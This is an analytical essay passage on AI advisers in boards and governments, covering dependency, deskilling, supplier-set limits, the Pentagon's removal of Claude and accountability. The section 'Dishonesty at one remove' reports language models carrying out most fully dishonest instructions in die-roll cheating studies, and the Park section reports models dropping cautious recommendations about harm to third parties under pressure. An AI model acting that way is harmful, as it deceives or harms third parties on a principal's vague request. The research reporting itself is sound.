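The closest thing to a field trial took place at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with $85 million in revenue. *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) describes a year of executive meetings there, starting in October 2023, in which researchers tried three ways of using ChatGPT. They gave it the agenda and shared its suggestions as each item came up, asked it questions during the discussion, and had it answer the executives' questions afterwards. The meetings dealt with real decisions, and during that year the firm chose to close its Austrian factory, sell another in Slovakia and enter the American market.

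The executives found the AI's suggestions clichéd when nobody guided it, but found it very useful when a human adviser with experience of strategy wrote the prompts. They had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences, so waiting for the clumsy AI made them stop and think. The researchers were surprised that this was its greatest benefit.

The executives also began to rely on ChatGPT. Before one announcement, it produced a long list of things to consider but left out the legal implications. The executives might normally have raised these themselves, but this time nobody did, apparently because the list looked complete. They had to fix the problem later. Stadler and Reeves call this the "completeness illusion". It is a different danger from following bad advice, since everything on the list may have been sensible.

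The study covered one company, had no comparison group, and measured success by the opinions of the two brothers who run the company. Reeves also works for Boston Consulting Group, which sells the kind of human guidance that the study found necessary. The AI was a 2023 model. Current models would give less clichéd answers, but they are also quicker and smoother, so the useful interruptions may have gone and the illusion of completeness has probably grown stronger.

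An AI can narrow a discussion before it begins. Shein (2025), in *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’*, reports on interviews suggesting that boards could lose influence if chairs let AI draft agendas and form committees. A chair who only edits an AI's agenda may never consider what matters most this quarter, which she would have to work out if she wrote the agenda herself.

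*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes a simulation by the business schools INSEAD and Wharton in which six boards of human executives and one board made up entirely of AI chatbots discussed the same business problem. Human experts and AI assessors judged the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts and the chair's performance, and the AI board did better on almost all of them. The humans went back and forth over options and had barely engaged with the board papers, while the AI board cited figures from the papers and reached clear resolutions.

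The simulation provides little evidence about whether AI would improve a human board, because no human board had an AI to consult. It included only one AI board, and executives in an exercise have less reason to read the board papers than directors who could face a lawsuit. Nobody could find out whether the AI board's decisions would have worked, and assessors may easily have mistaken clear language for good judgement.

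It will most likely make directors on real boards more willing to defer to AI. Many executives say they already are. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, INSEAD's summary of the research, mentions a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives trusted business advice from AI more than advice from colleagues or friends.

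An AI that listens to meetings could also make members more guarded. A director at Board Intelligence told Stern that a recording of every remark might be used against a board in court. Members who worry about this may keep their doubts to themselves, which would cancel some of the benefit that Córdova and colleagues found.

### A million and a half conversations

Experiments show what people do when researchers are watching. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025.

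They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a member of the investment board asks an AI about selling the stake in the water company. The AI could mislead her about the company's debts. It could talk her into caring only about returns, when she had thought the fund owed something to the region. Or she could let it write her statement to the board and find later that she had argued for something she doesn't believe.

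Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Among the three types of disempowerment, severe potential was most common for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief or acted on it appeared in 0.048%. Signs that people had done something they regretted or that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018%, often after they had sent a message the AI wrote for them.

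These rates are low, and the second pair are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret listening to it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

The rates vary widely by subject. A moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. People seem to let the AI decide more for them when a question involves values. If so, the nine board members have less to fear when they ask an AI to check a bond calculation than when they ask how much risk savers should bear. This is only a guess, because it applies the finding to people very different from the lonely or anxious consumers in many of the worst cases.

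Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. So a board can't tell whether its members still think for themselves by asking whether they like the AI. For the same reason, the brothers' opinions at Giesswein and the groups' satisfaction in Lee and colleagues' experiment are doubtful evidence of independent thinking.

### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

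Governments often promise that a human will stay in control of AI. Critics reply that requiring human control doesn't work well because people can't reliably notice the mistakes of a system that usually has more information than they do. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* cites research in which people overseeing a system became complacent. If that is typical, the requirement reassures the public without protecting it, and may lead an institution to use a system it would otherwise have thought too risky.

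Simple arithmetic makes the objection stronger. Suppose the AI is right in a share $r$ of decisions. A human reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its good recommendations. Review then improves the results only if

$$(1-r)\,c > r f.$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer overturns 5% of its good advice, she has to catch more than 45% of its mistakes to improve on the AI's decisions. If the AI is right 98% of the time and she still overturns 5% of its good advice, she makes the decisions worse even if she catches every mistake. As the AI improves, a reviewer has to get better at telling good advice from bad just to avoid making decisions worse, while getting less practice at finding errors.

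The best reply is that overseers fail largely because institutions give them the wrong job and prepare them badly for it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents and incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. They agree that automation bias can erode people's control of a system, but argue that training, design and better procedures can reduce the bias. For example, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people in 2003. An automated aid made the first error, according to Horowitz and Kahn, but the organisation could have changed its established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, which they say helped turn the error into a disaster.

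The arithmetic also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the fund's AI makes many small errors and very rarely proposes something ruinous, a reviewer can ignore the small errors and look only for ruinous proposals. She will then seldom overturn good advice, and a ruinous proposal, such as heavy borrowing, is easier to spot than a slightly poor forecast.

This reply works for errors that somebody can describe in advance. It doesn't defend a rule that only requires a human to approve each decision, and the Dutch police study suggests that this person would miss errors that match what she already thinks. A legislator who wants human oversight should therefore say what the overseer has to look for, and ask the institution to show, by planting errors if necessary, that its overseers find it.

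### The same AI for years

The groups in Córdova and colleagues' trial met once, for a conversation that could be as short as five minutes. A board that works with an AI for years may respond very differently. Its members may find an AI that plays devil's advocate interesting at first, then stop listening once they learn that it always objects.

They could also become wiser. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the people who knew most about AI followed its advice least. But the study compared different people at one moment, and those who knew a lot about AI may have been more sceptical to begin with. At Giesswein, the one case here that lasted a year, experience made the executives rely on the AI more.

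Aalto University's *The Role of AI in Revolutionizing Strategy Formulation and Execution* describes a study closer to what is needed. Researchers conducted 78 interviews with members of seven management boards and AI specialists at three industrial companies, and observed 18 strategy meetings. Such observation can reveal habits as they form. To learn whether the AI caused those habits, researchers would also have to follow similar boards that use it differently, for long enough that their membership changes.

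In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that the others lacked, and the AI was useful because it helped to draw them out. A real board could also lose this benefit over time. Its members know different things because they have separate careers, contacts and reading. If all nine prepare for every meeting from the same AI's summary, they will gradually have less to tell each other, and even a very good facilitator can't make up for that. The fund could watch for this by counting the facts that only one member brought to each discussion, and checking whether the number falls from year to year.

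## Can an institution remove an AI that it has come to rely on?

The investment board can quickly vote to stop using its AI, but whether it can still do its work afterward depends on what has changed since it adopted the system.

The fund's staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves, or the people who had it may have left. Staff may have rebuilt their work around the AI, keeping records in a format only the AI can use and scheduling just one night for an analysis. The fund may rely on a single supplier, whose system holds three years of notes on what the board prefers. It may also have taken on work that people could never do at the same volume. If an AI can read the reports of 3,000 companies, the fund can own shares in all of them and vote at every annual meeting, which a dozen analysts couldn't manage however good they were.

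A new supplier could end the fund's reliance on the old one within months but would not restore lost skills, which take years of hiring and practice to rebuild. People could not handle the extra volume of work that the AI took on, so the fund would have to sell most of its holdings or use another AI.

### Competence and control

Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl described in 2020 a dilemma for anyone who governs through others. A principal wants a capable agent, because an incapable one will fail at the task. But an agent who knows far more than the principal is hard to monitor and overrule, so the principal loses control. If the principal instead chooses a weaker agent or restricts a strong one, the work suffers.

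In economic models of advice, a better-informed adviser has real authority over one decision at a time. The problem can grow over several years, because a principal who no longer does the work forgets how to do it, and the gap in competence then widens even if the adviser never improves.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the dilemma to governments that use AI. They expect that people won't be able to assess how the system reaches its decisions, easily take the work back once the government has cut its staff, or effectively challenge a decision they think is wrong. They call this "failure by success". The savings come first and encourage wider use, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later. None of this requires an AI with aims of its own. The government's bargaining position also gets worse. It often has to accept a supplier's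 standard terms from the start, and once its human experts have gone, it can hardly threaten to manage without the supplier.

The dilemma is less strict for AI than for people, because able people may resent close control and leave, whereas developers can restrict even a very capable AI. Such an AI becomes hard to remove when the client stops keeping people who can do the work. The client can choose to keep them, but if the AI is competent it will be tempting not to, since few boards will go on paying analysts to repeat what a good system already does.

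### A British survey about losing control

Wuttke and colleagues tested how the public reacts to these problems. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. They analysed the answers of the 1,198 who passed at least one of two attention checks. Each person read three short descriptions of how a public service works, on tax, welfare benefits and bail, and answered questions after each.

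Every description came in five versions, assigned at random. In the human version of the tax story, officials check returns by hand, slowly and with some mistakes. In the second version, an AI checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive sooner and the government saves money. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a problem:

- **Dependency.** The government laid off many tax auditors. When the AI made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody left could find the cause, and a return to human checking was hardly possible.
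- **Contestability.** An official still signs every assessment but has no time to read it, and the AI also handles the first review of any objection.
- **Assessability.** The manufacturer won't disclose how it trained the system, and the system gives no reasons for its decisions.

People then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that they and the country were losing control over important decisions.

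| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI with benefits | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI with benefits and contestability problem | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI with benefits and assessability problem | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The favourable version raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. When they read about any of the three problems, trust fell below its level in the human version and the sense of lost control rose by about 1.3 points. Between 66% and 71% then wanted the government to use less AI. The effect on trust was weaker for welfare, the only field where neither the dependency version nor the contestability version lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

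These effects are partly as large as they are because of the stories' wording. The tax story about dependency said the authority was "at the mercy of the AI system", and the contestability story ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described a human tax office that had failed as badly, so the experiment can't separate dislike of dependence on AI from dislike of a government that handles taxes badly. The stories were also hypothetical, and each person read them in one sitting, while failure by success is a prediction about years of use.

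A preliminary test with 301 other people gives somewhat cleaner evidence. Agreement that the government could no longer function effectively without AI rose by 1.6 points among those who read the dependency version, but it also rose by 0.8 points among those who read only about the benefits. People apparently suspect that a government that uses AI well will come to need it.

The results also suggest that governments have a reason not to disclose how much they depend on AI. A ministry can expect to lose more trust by listing the tasks it can no longer do without AI than it would gain by publishing its savings from AI. The public may therefore never see an institution's own estimate of its dependence unless someone requires the institution to publish it.

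### How fast people lose skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks through a camera for growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

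This is a fall of about a fifth in one season among specialists who were still practising. Sahoo's equation predicts a slower loss than this, even for people who never practise.

Lost skill probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Nobody assigned the two periods at random, so anything else that changed at the centres could have affected the result. One such change was the workload, which rose from 795 examinations before the AI arrived to 1,382 after, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own before it arrived. An AI built to raise detection shouldn't lower it, which suggests that the later patients had fewer growths or that working conditions had worsened. The true loss of skill is probably smaller than six percentage points, and three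 months is too short to show whether it would have grown or whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one, and they weren't significantly faster. Because the programmers were assigned to the two groups at random, this is better evidence of cause than the Polish study, though it covers only one short task and an immediate quiz. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things generally learned more than those who had it write the code.

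For an institution that plans to last, the programmers may be the more worrying case. The fund's present analysts learned to value a company before they had an AI, and they might regain most of that ability within months. Their successors would never have had it. One of Wuttke and colleagues' invented stories describes this stage in the courts, where new judges learn mainly how to interpret the AI's risk scores. An institution can reach this stage without dismissing anyone, as its older staff retire.

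### Limits that the supplier sets

A client may also depend on its supplier for judgements about what matters. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) notes that developers train commercial models towards values such as safety and honesty before selling access to them. The client can write instructions and supply documents, but it can't undo the training. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations a model can still give after this training. Instructions can move the model's advice within this range but can't widen it.

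Suppose an AI has to choose between two options, and when somebody asks neutrally it recommends the cautious one with probability $p_0$. For the board to get the other recommendation most of the time, its instructions have to bring that probability below one half. Park measures how far this is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. The distance to even odds, which Park calls the reversal threshold, works out as

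$$\kappa_{\text{rev}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

If the AI recommends caution 90% of the time, the threshold for reversing that recommendation is 0.51 nats. At 99% it is 1.61, and at 99.9% it is 2.76. If the supplier's training prevents the model from moving that far, no instruction will reverse the recommendation. A board that asks each question once could hardly tell the 90% system from the 99% one, since both nearly always recommend caution, yet the second must move about three times as far to change its answer.

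Park tested four models on 20 business decisions. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop production to find the source. Park asked each question neutrally, and then with an added sentence or two about shareholders' interests, a financial crisis or competition, repeating each version 50 times. The results cover only decisions where the model had favoured the cautious option to begin with.

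| Model | Decisions where it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two versions of Llama have the same design, so the difference between them comes from the later training. The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so a client's choice of supplier partly determines which questions the model may reverse on.

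A second test asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups with competing claims on a company. Before the training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings remained about as lopsided but favoured different groups. If the fund's AI had such a leaning, that leaning could influence how the fund votes its shares, even though no member had chosen it.

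These results probably overstate how rigid an AI would be in real use. The models were small, and Park deliberately kept the prompts short. One sentence about possible bankruptcy is a weak reason to keep a contaminated factory running, and many boards would want an adviser that held firm. The untrained Llama was also close to 50/50 on many questions, so its flexibility may reflect indifference more than good judgement. A fairer test of steerability would give the model the institution's own policy, with reasons, and see whether the model follows it. Park also infers how much movement the supplier allows from how little the model moved, without observing it directly.

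None of these objections affects the point about who holds control. If the fund finds a limit it dislikes, it can live with it, change supplier or take that kind of decision away from the AI. Suppliers can also change the limits whenever they update a model, so Park recommends repeating the tests at every update.

Park also conjectures that this dependence may grow as organisations hand over their most contested decisions first, because an AI with fixed leanings can settle an argument that nobody in the organisation wants to have, such as whether customers or shareholders should bear a cost. Organisations may then gradually forget how to settle these arguments themselves. For nine people whose job is largely to settle such questions, this would be a worse loss than forgetting how to value a bond.

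### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude, which it had built deep into its classified systems. Analysts used Claude to sort and study intelligence in Maven, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir, and the military was using Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over terms of use. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail. Anthropic replied that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates basic rights. Unlike the trained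 limits that Park studied, these limits were in a contract, so the client could read and dispute them.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that President Trump told the whole government the next day to stop using the company's products, and that the dispute was over a contract worth up to $200 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the removal order to 6 March, with a 180-day deadline.

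The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and the government-wide ban as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about constrained models shutting down during an operation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

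The Pentagon found a new supplier within hours of the ban on Anthropic, but moving the work took about seven months. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems on the day of the ban. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start the change, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved.

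The department had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC story carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to stop by the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

So a very large institution did remove an AI it relied on, in wartime and roughly a month late. It is less clear how much the work suffered. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief said the change hadn't disrupted operations. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok far faster. Both men had an interest in describing the change as smooth, and users' preference for a model is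 poor evidence that their analysis is as good as before.

The Pentagon also had advantages that few institutions have. Several rival models were about as capable as Claude, their makers wanted the business, and the analysts used the model through a contractor's platform, which probably made the swap easier. The fund might also have equally capable models to choose from, but it would be a much smaller customer.

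The Pentagon replaced one AI with others and never had to do without AI. It ended its reliance on a single supplier, a reliance Michael called a mistake regardless of the dispute. But it may well be growing more dependent on AI in other ways. One official told Vincent that his staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. This builds skill with the tools, but it also means that nobody in his office practises working without them.

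The Pentagon still faced limits from its supplier after it switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, and it later amended its agreement. According to Scientific American, the amendment added the surveillance safeguards that Anthropic had wanted, and it came after OpenAI's chief executive faced internal and public pressure. When the leading suppliers all face similar pressure from staff and customers, a client that leaves one over its terms may find similar terms at another.

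### Measuring the cost of removal

An institution can estimate how difficult removing an AI would be before it has to do it. The fund would need two trials, one of leaving its supplier and one of working without AI altogether, because the two are very different.

In the first test, the staff give a month's work to a rival supplier's system. In the second, they switch the AI off without warning for two weeks and the analysts write the papers themselves. In both, someone who doesn't know how the staff produced each paper judges whether it is good enough. To find out whether the analysts have lost skill or the fund's processes have been rebuilt around the AI, the fund could give half the analysts their records in the old format. If those analysts do much better than the others, the main problem is the format, which is cheaper to fix. If even the best of them write good papers but far too few,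 the problem is volume.

If the shortfall shrinks steadily to zero as the fund recovers, the cost of removal is roughly

$$R = F + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,g\,T.$$

$F$ is the one-off cost of hiring, training and rebuilding, $v$ is the value of an acceptable paper, $g$ is the number of papers a month that the fund can't produce at first, and $T$ is the number of months it needs to recover.

Suppose the fund needs 200 papers a month, each worth $2,000. If it switches to the rival's system, it falls 30 papers a month short at first, recovers steadily over four months and spends $200,000 on the move, for a total cost of $320,000. If it stops using AI altogether, it falls 120 a month short at first, recovers steadily over two years and spends $1 million on hiring, for a total cost of about $3.9 million. The fund could therefore change supplier fairly easily, but giving up AI would cost about twelve times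 as much.

The smaller figure limits what the supplier can demand. Over a four-year contract, it could charge up to $80,000 a year more than its rival before the fund would save money by leaving. The larger figure matters if all the suppliers raise their prices together, or if all of them set a limit the board can't accept.

A two-week trial can understate the disruption of removing the AI, because people can put off difficult work for a fortnight, or overstate it, because they are rustiest in the first few days. It also can't measure the recovery time, which the fund would have to estimate from how long its last few recruits took to become useful. Repeating the trial each year would give the analysts some practice and help show whether the disruption is growing. If it doubles from one year to the next, that is a warning even if both figures are rough.

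The results are most useful before the fund lets any analysts go. Once they have left, the board can still measure the shortfall, but it can no longer avoid it cheaply by keeping them.

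## Who answers for a decision that an AI took part in?

Suppose the investment board sells its stake in the regional water company on its AI's advice, and within a year the buyer doubles water bills. A parliamentary committee asks the chair who decided to sell. The board voted seven to two for the sale, but an analyst wrote the question the AI answered, and the supplier had updated the model a fortnight earlier. The board members, the analyst and the supplier can each truthfully point to someone else's part in the decision.

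The committee can't usefully punish an AI, so people will have to answer for the sale. It's hard to work out which people should answer, and for what.

### How responsibility gets lost

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group. He wanted to judge each official separately, by asking whether her actions contributed to the result and whether she acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

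Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that many people had helped design, sell and run, and that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She added that people accept bugs as inevitable and blame the computer itself, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them.

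Thompson's method would help the committee assign much of the responsibility for selling the water company stake. The two members who voted against the sale bear little blame. The analyst shares the blame if she knew that an earlier committee had asked the fund to keep the stake and left this out of her question. The seven who voted for the sale are harder to judge. They can plead ignorance because nobody could tell them why the AI preferred a sale, but they chose to vote without knowing.

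In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that some cases would leave nobody to blame. He held that a person is responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she knows roughly what it will do and can control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine can't deserve it either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

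The obvious reply is that somebody chose to use a machine she couldn't predict. A tiger's owner can't foresee which visitor it will bite, but she knows that it is dangerous. This reply works well when the danger was known in advance and less well when the AI had performed faultlessly for three years. Even if no board member deserves blame for a freak error, the law can still require the fund to explain what happened and pay for the damage. Matthias's gap is therefore narrower than it sounds, though this doesn't help a committee decide whether to dismiss anyone.

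Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, in which people blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She discussed Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots did make errors, but design decisions had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

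Britain's Post Office provides a worse example. Its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and for years it insisted that branch managers had taken the money. Courts convicted more than 900 of them. Horizon was ordinary software, and the managers had no way to inspect it.

In the fund, the analyst whose name is on the paper is the most likely to be blamed. She is junior and easy to identify, and she may have had an hour to check work that the AI did overnight. The nine members chose the system, could have refused to use it, and set her deadline, which puts them in a different position from the Air France pilots.

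### Dishonesty at one remove

Bringing an AI into a decision can also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a series of die rolls and could earn more money by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

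Some people gave the machine explicit rules, such as what to report after a three. Others chose honest or dishonest examples for it to learn from. A third group only set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

| How people did the task | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose its training examples | About 50% |
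| Set a goal | 12–16% |

People cheated more when their instructions to the machine were vaguer. Someone can move a dial towards profit without specifying how the machine should pursue it, and so avoid spelling out a lie such as "report a six whenever you see a three". The pattern was similar whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to language models or to other people. They didn't consistently ask the machines for more cheating, but the models carried out most of the fully dishonest instructions, while most of the human agents refused. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about ethics did, but usually didn't end it.

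The sums were small, and participants did not have to explain themselves afterwards. Some of the cheating in the goal-setting group may also have happened because a dial with profit at one end made profit seem like a legitimate aim. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. But the effect of vague instructions depends on people, and there is little reason to think they have changed.

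Boards often give vague instructions. If the nine members tell the AI to "present the fund's property holdings in the best light", it may choose the most flattering valuation method, and no member will have asked for a false number. A human analyst might have objected. The committee should therefore ask for the instructions as well as the answer, and the board should write instructions that it wouldn't mind reading aloud. An instruction such as "Value each building at the price it would fetch this year" leaves much less room for the AI to produce a false number that no member asked for.

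### Duties that directors can't hand over

Company law is fairly firm that directors can hand over tasks but not their duties. Bana and Julka explain that duties of care and loyalty rest only with human directors, however much an AI informs their discussion. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. Boards needn't fully understand how an AI works before they use it, but they must question its output and oversee how the company selects and tests it. Some legal scholars would treat an AI's output like advice from an outside expert.

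The law can hold directors responsible for errors even when they relied on experts. In 2011 an Australian court found that the directors of the Centro property group had breached their duty by approving accounts that listed well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Managers had prepared the accounts and outside auditors had checked them, but the judge said the directors should have read them carefully enough to notice the error. He rejected the excuse that the board papers were too long, because a board can control the information it receives. A director who reads only an AI's summary might be found in breach for the same reasons.

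A company can't pass the blame to its software either. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the customer took a claim to a Canadian tribunal. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer.

This settles who is liable more clearly than who is at fault. A rule that the nine members answer for everything gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it could also leave them taking the blame for mistakes made by the supplier, which trained the model and set limits on what it will recommend.

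 Human approval alone doesn't solve this, for the reasons that critics such as Ben Green have given about oversight rules.

### An AI with a vote in Kazakhstan

On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the Prime Minister chairs its board. The fund holds $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), called SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights and said that it analyses the board's decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial matters.

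SKAI first took part in a meeting in October 2025. Birchall reports the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items", but how it voted is not public. The government's account of the meeting, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), covers only what SKAI reported. SKAI told the board that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge, a figure any competent member of staff could have supplied.

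The same account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, and 414 contracts with 516 producers the year before. The earlier contract count is oddly lower than the number of producers, unless several producers shared a contract. The 414 may be a typing mistake in the press release, the fund's records may be wrong, or SKAI may have misread them. The number is trivial, but a reader who wanted it corrected wouldn't know whether to ask the managers, the engineers or the press office.

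Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. It does not list how SKAI or anyone else voted. The board decides by simple majority. Only five of its 21 meetings that year took place in person, so at least one of the six SKAI took part in must have been an absentee meeting, in which members send in ballots.

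That creates a legal problem, which Ospanov (2025) raised on behalf of a Central Asian law firm in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. An AI can't sign a ballot, so a person presumably has to sign for it. People also upload the papers SKAI reads and configure how it takes part. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, and Ospanov thinks a court might see this help as delegation. Whoever uploads the papers also has some influence over a vote on the board of a $96 billion fund, without holding a seat on it.

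### Whether the appointment was lawful

Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that SKAI's appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. The likeliest ground, set out by Ospanov, is that Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a separate law on the fund lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov replies that this law determines who chooses the directors but doesn't change who can be one. That seems right, since the fund's reading would apparently let the government elect a company or a child to the board.

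The fund's own railway company follows the ordinary rule. Only individuals may serve as its directors, and they may not delegate their duties, according to the *Summary of the Constitution of the Company* in its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing.

If the appointment is unlawful, the board's decisions could be open to challenge. A director who voted against a decision or missed the meeting can go to court if the board broke the required procedures. A shareholder whose interests the decision harms can too, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. The fund's bondholders have no such right under these provisions. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision.

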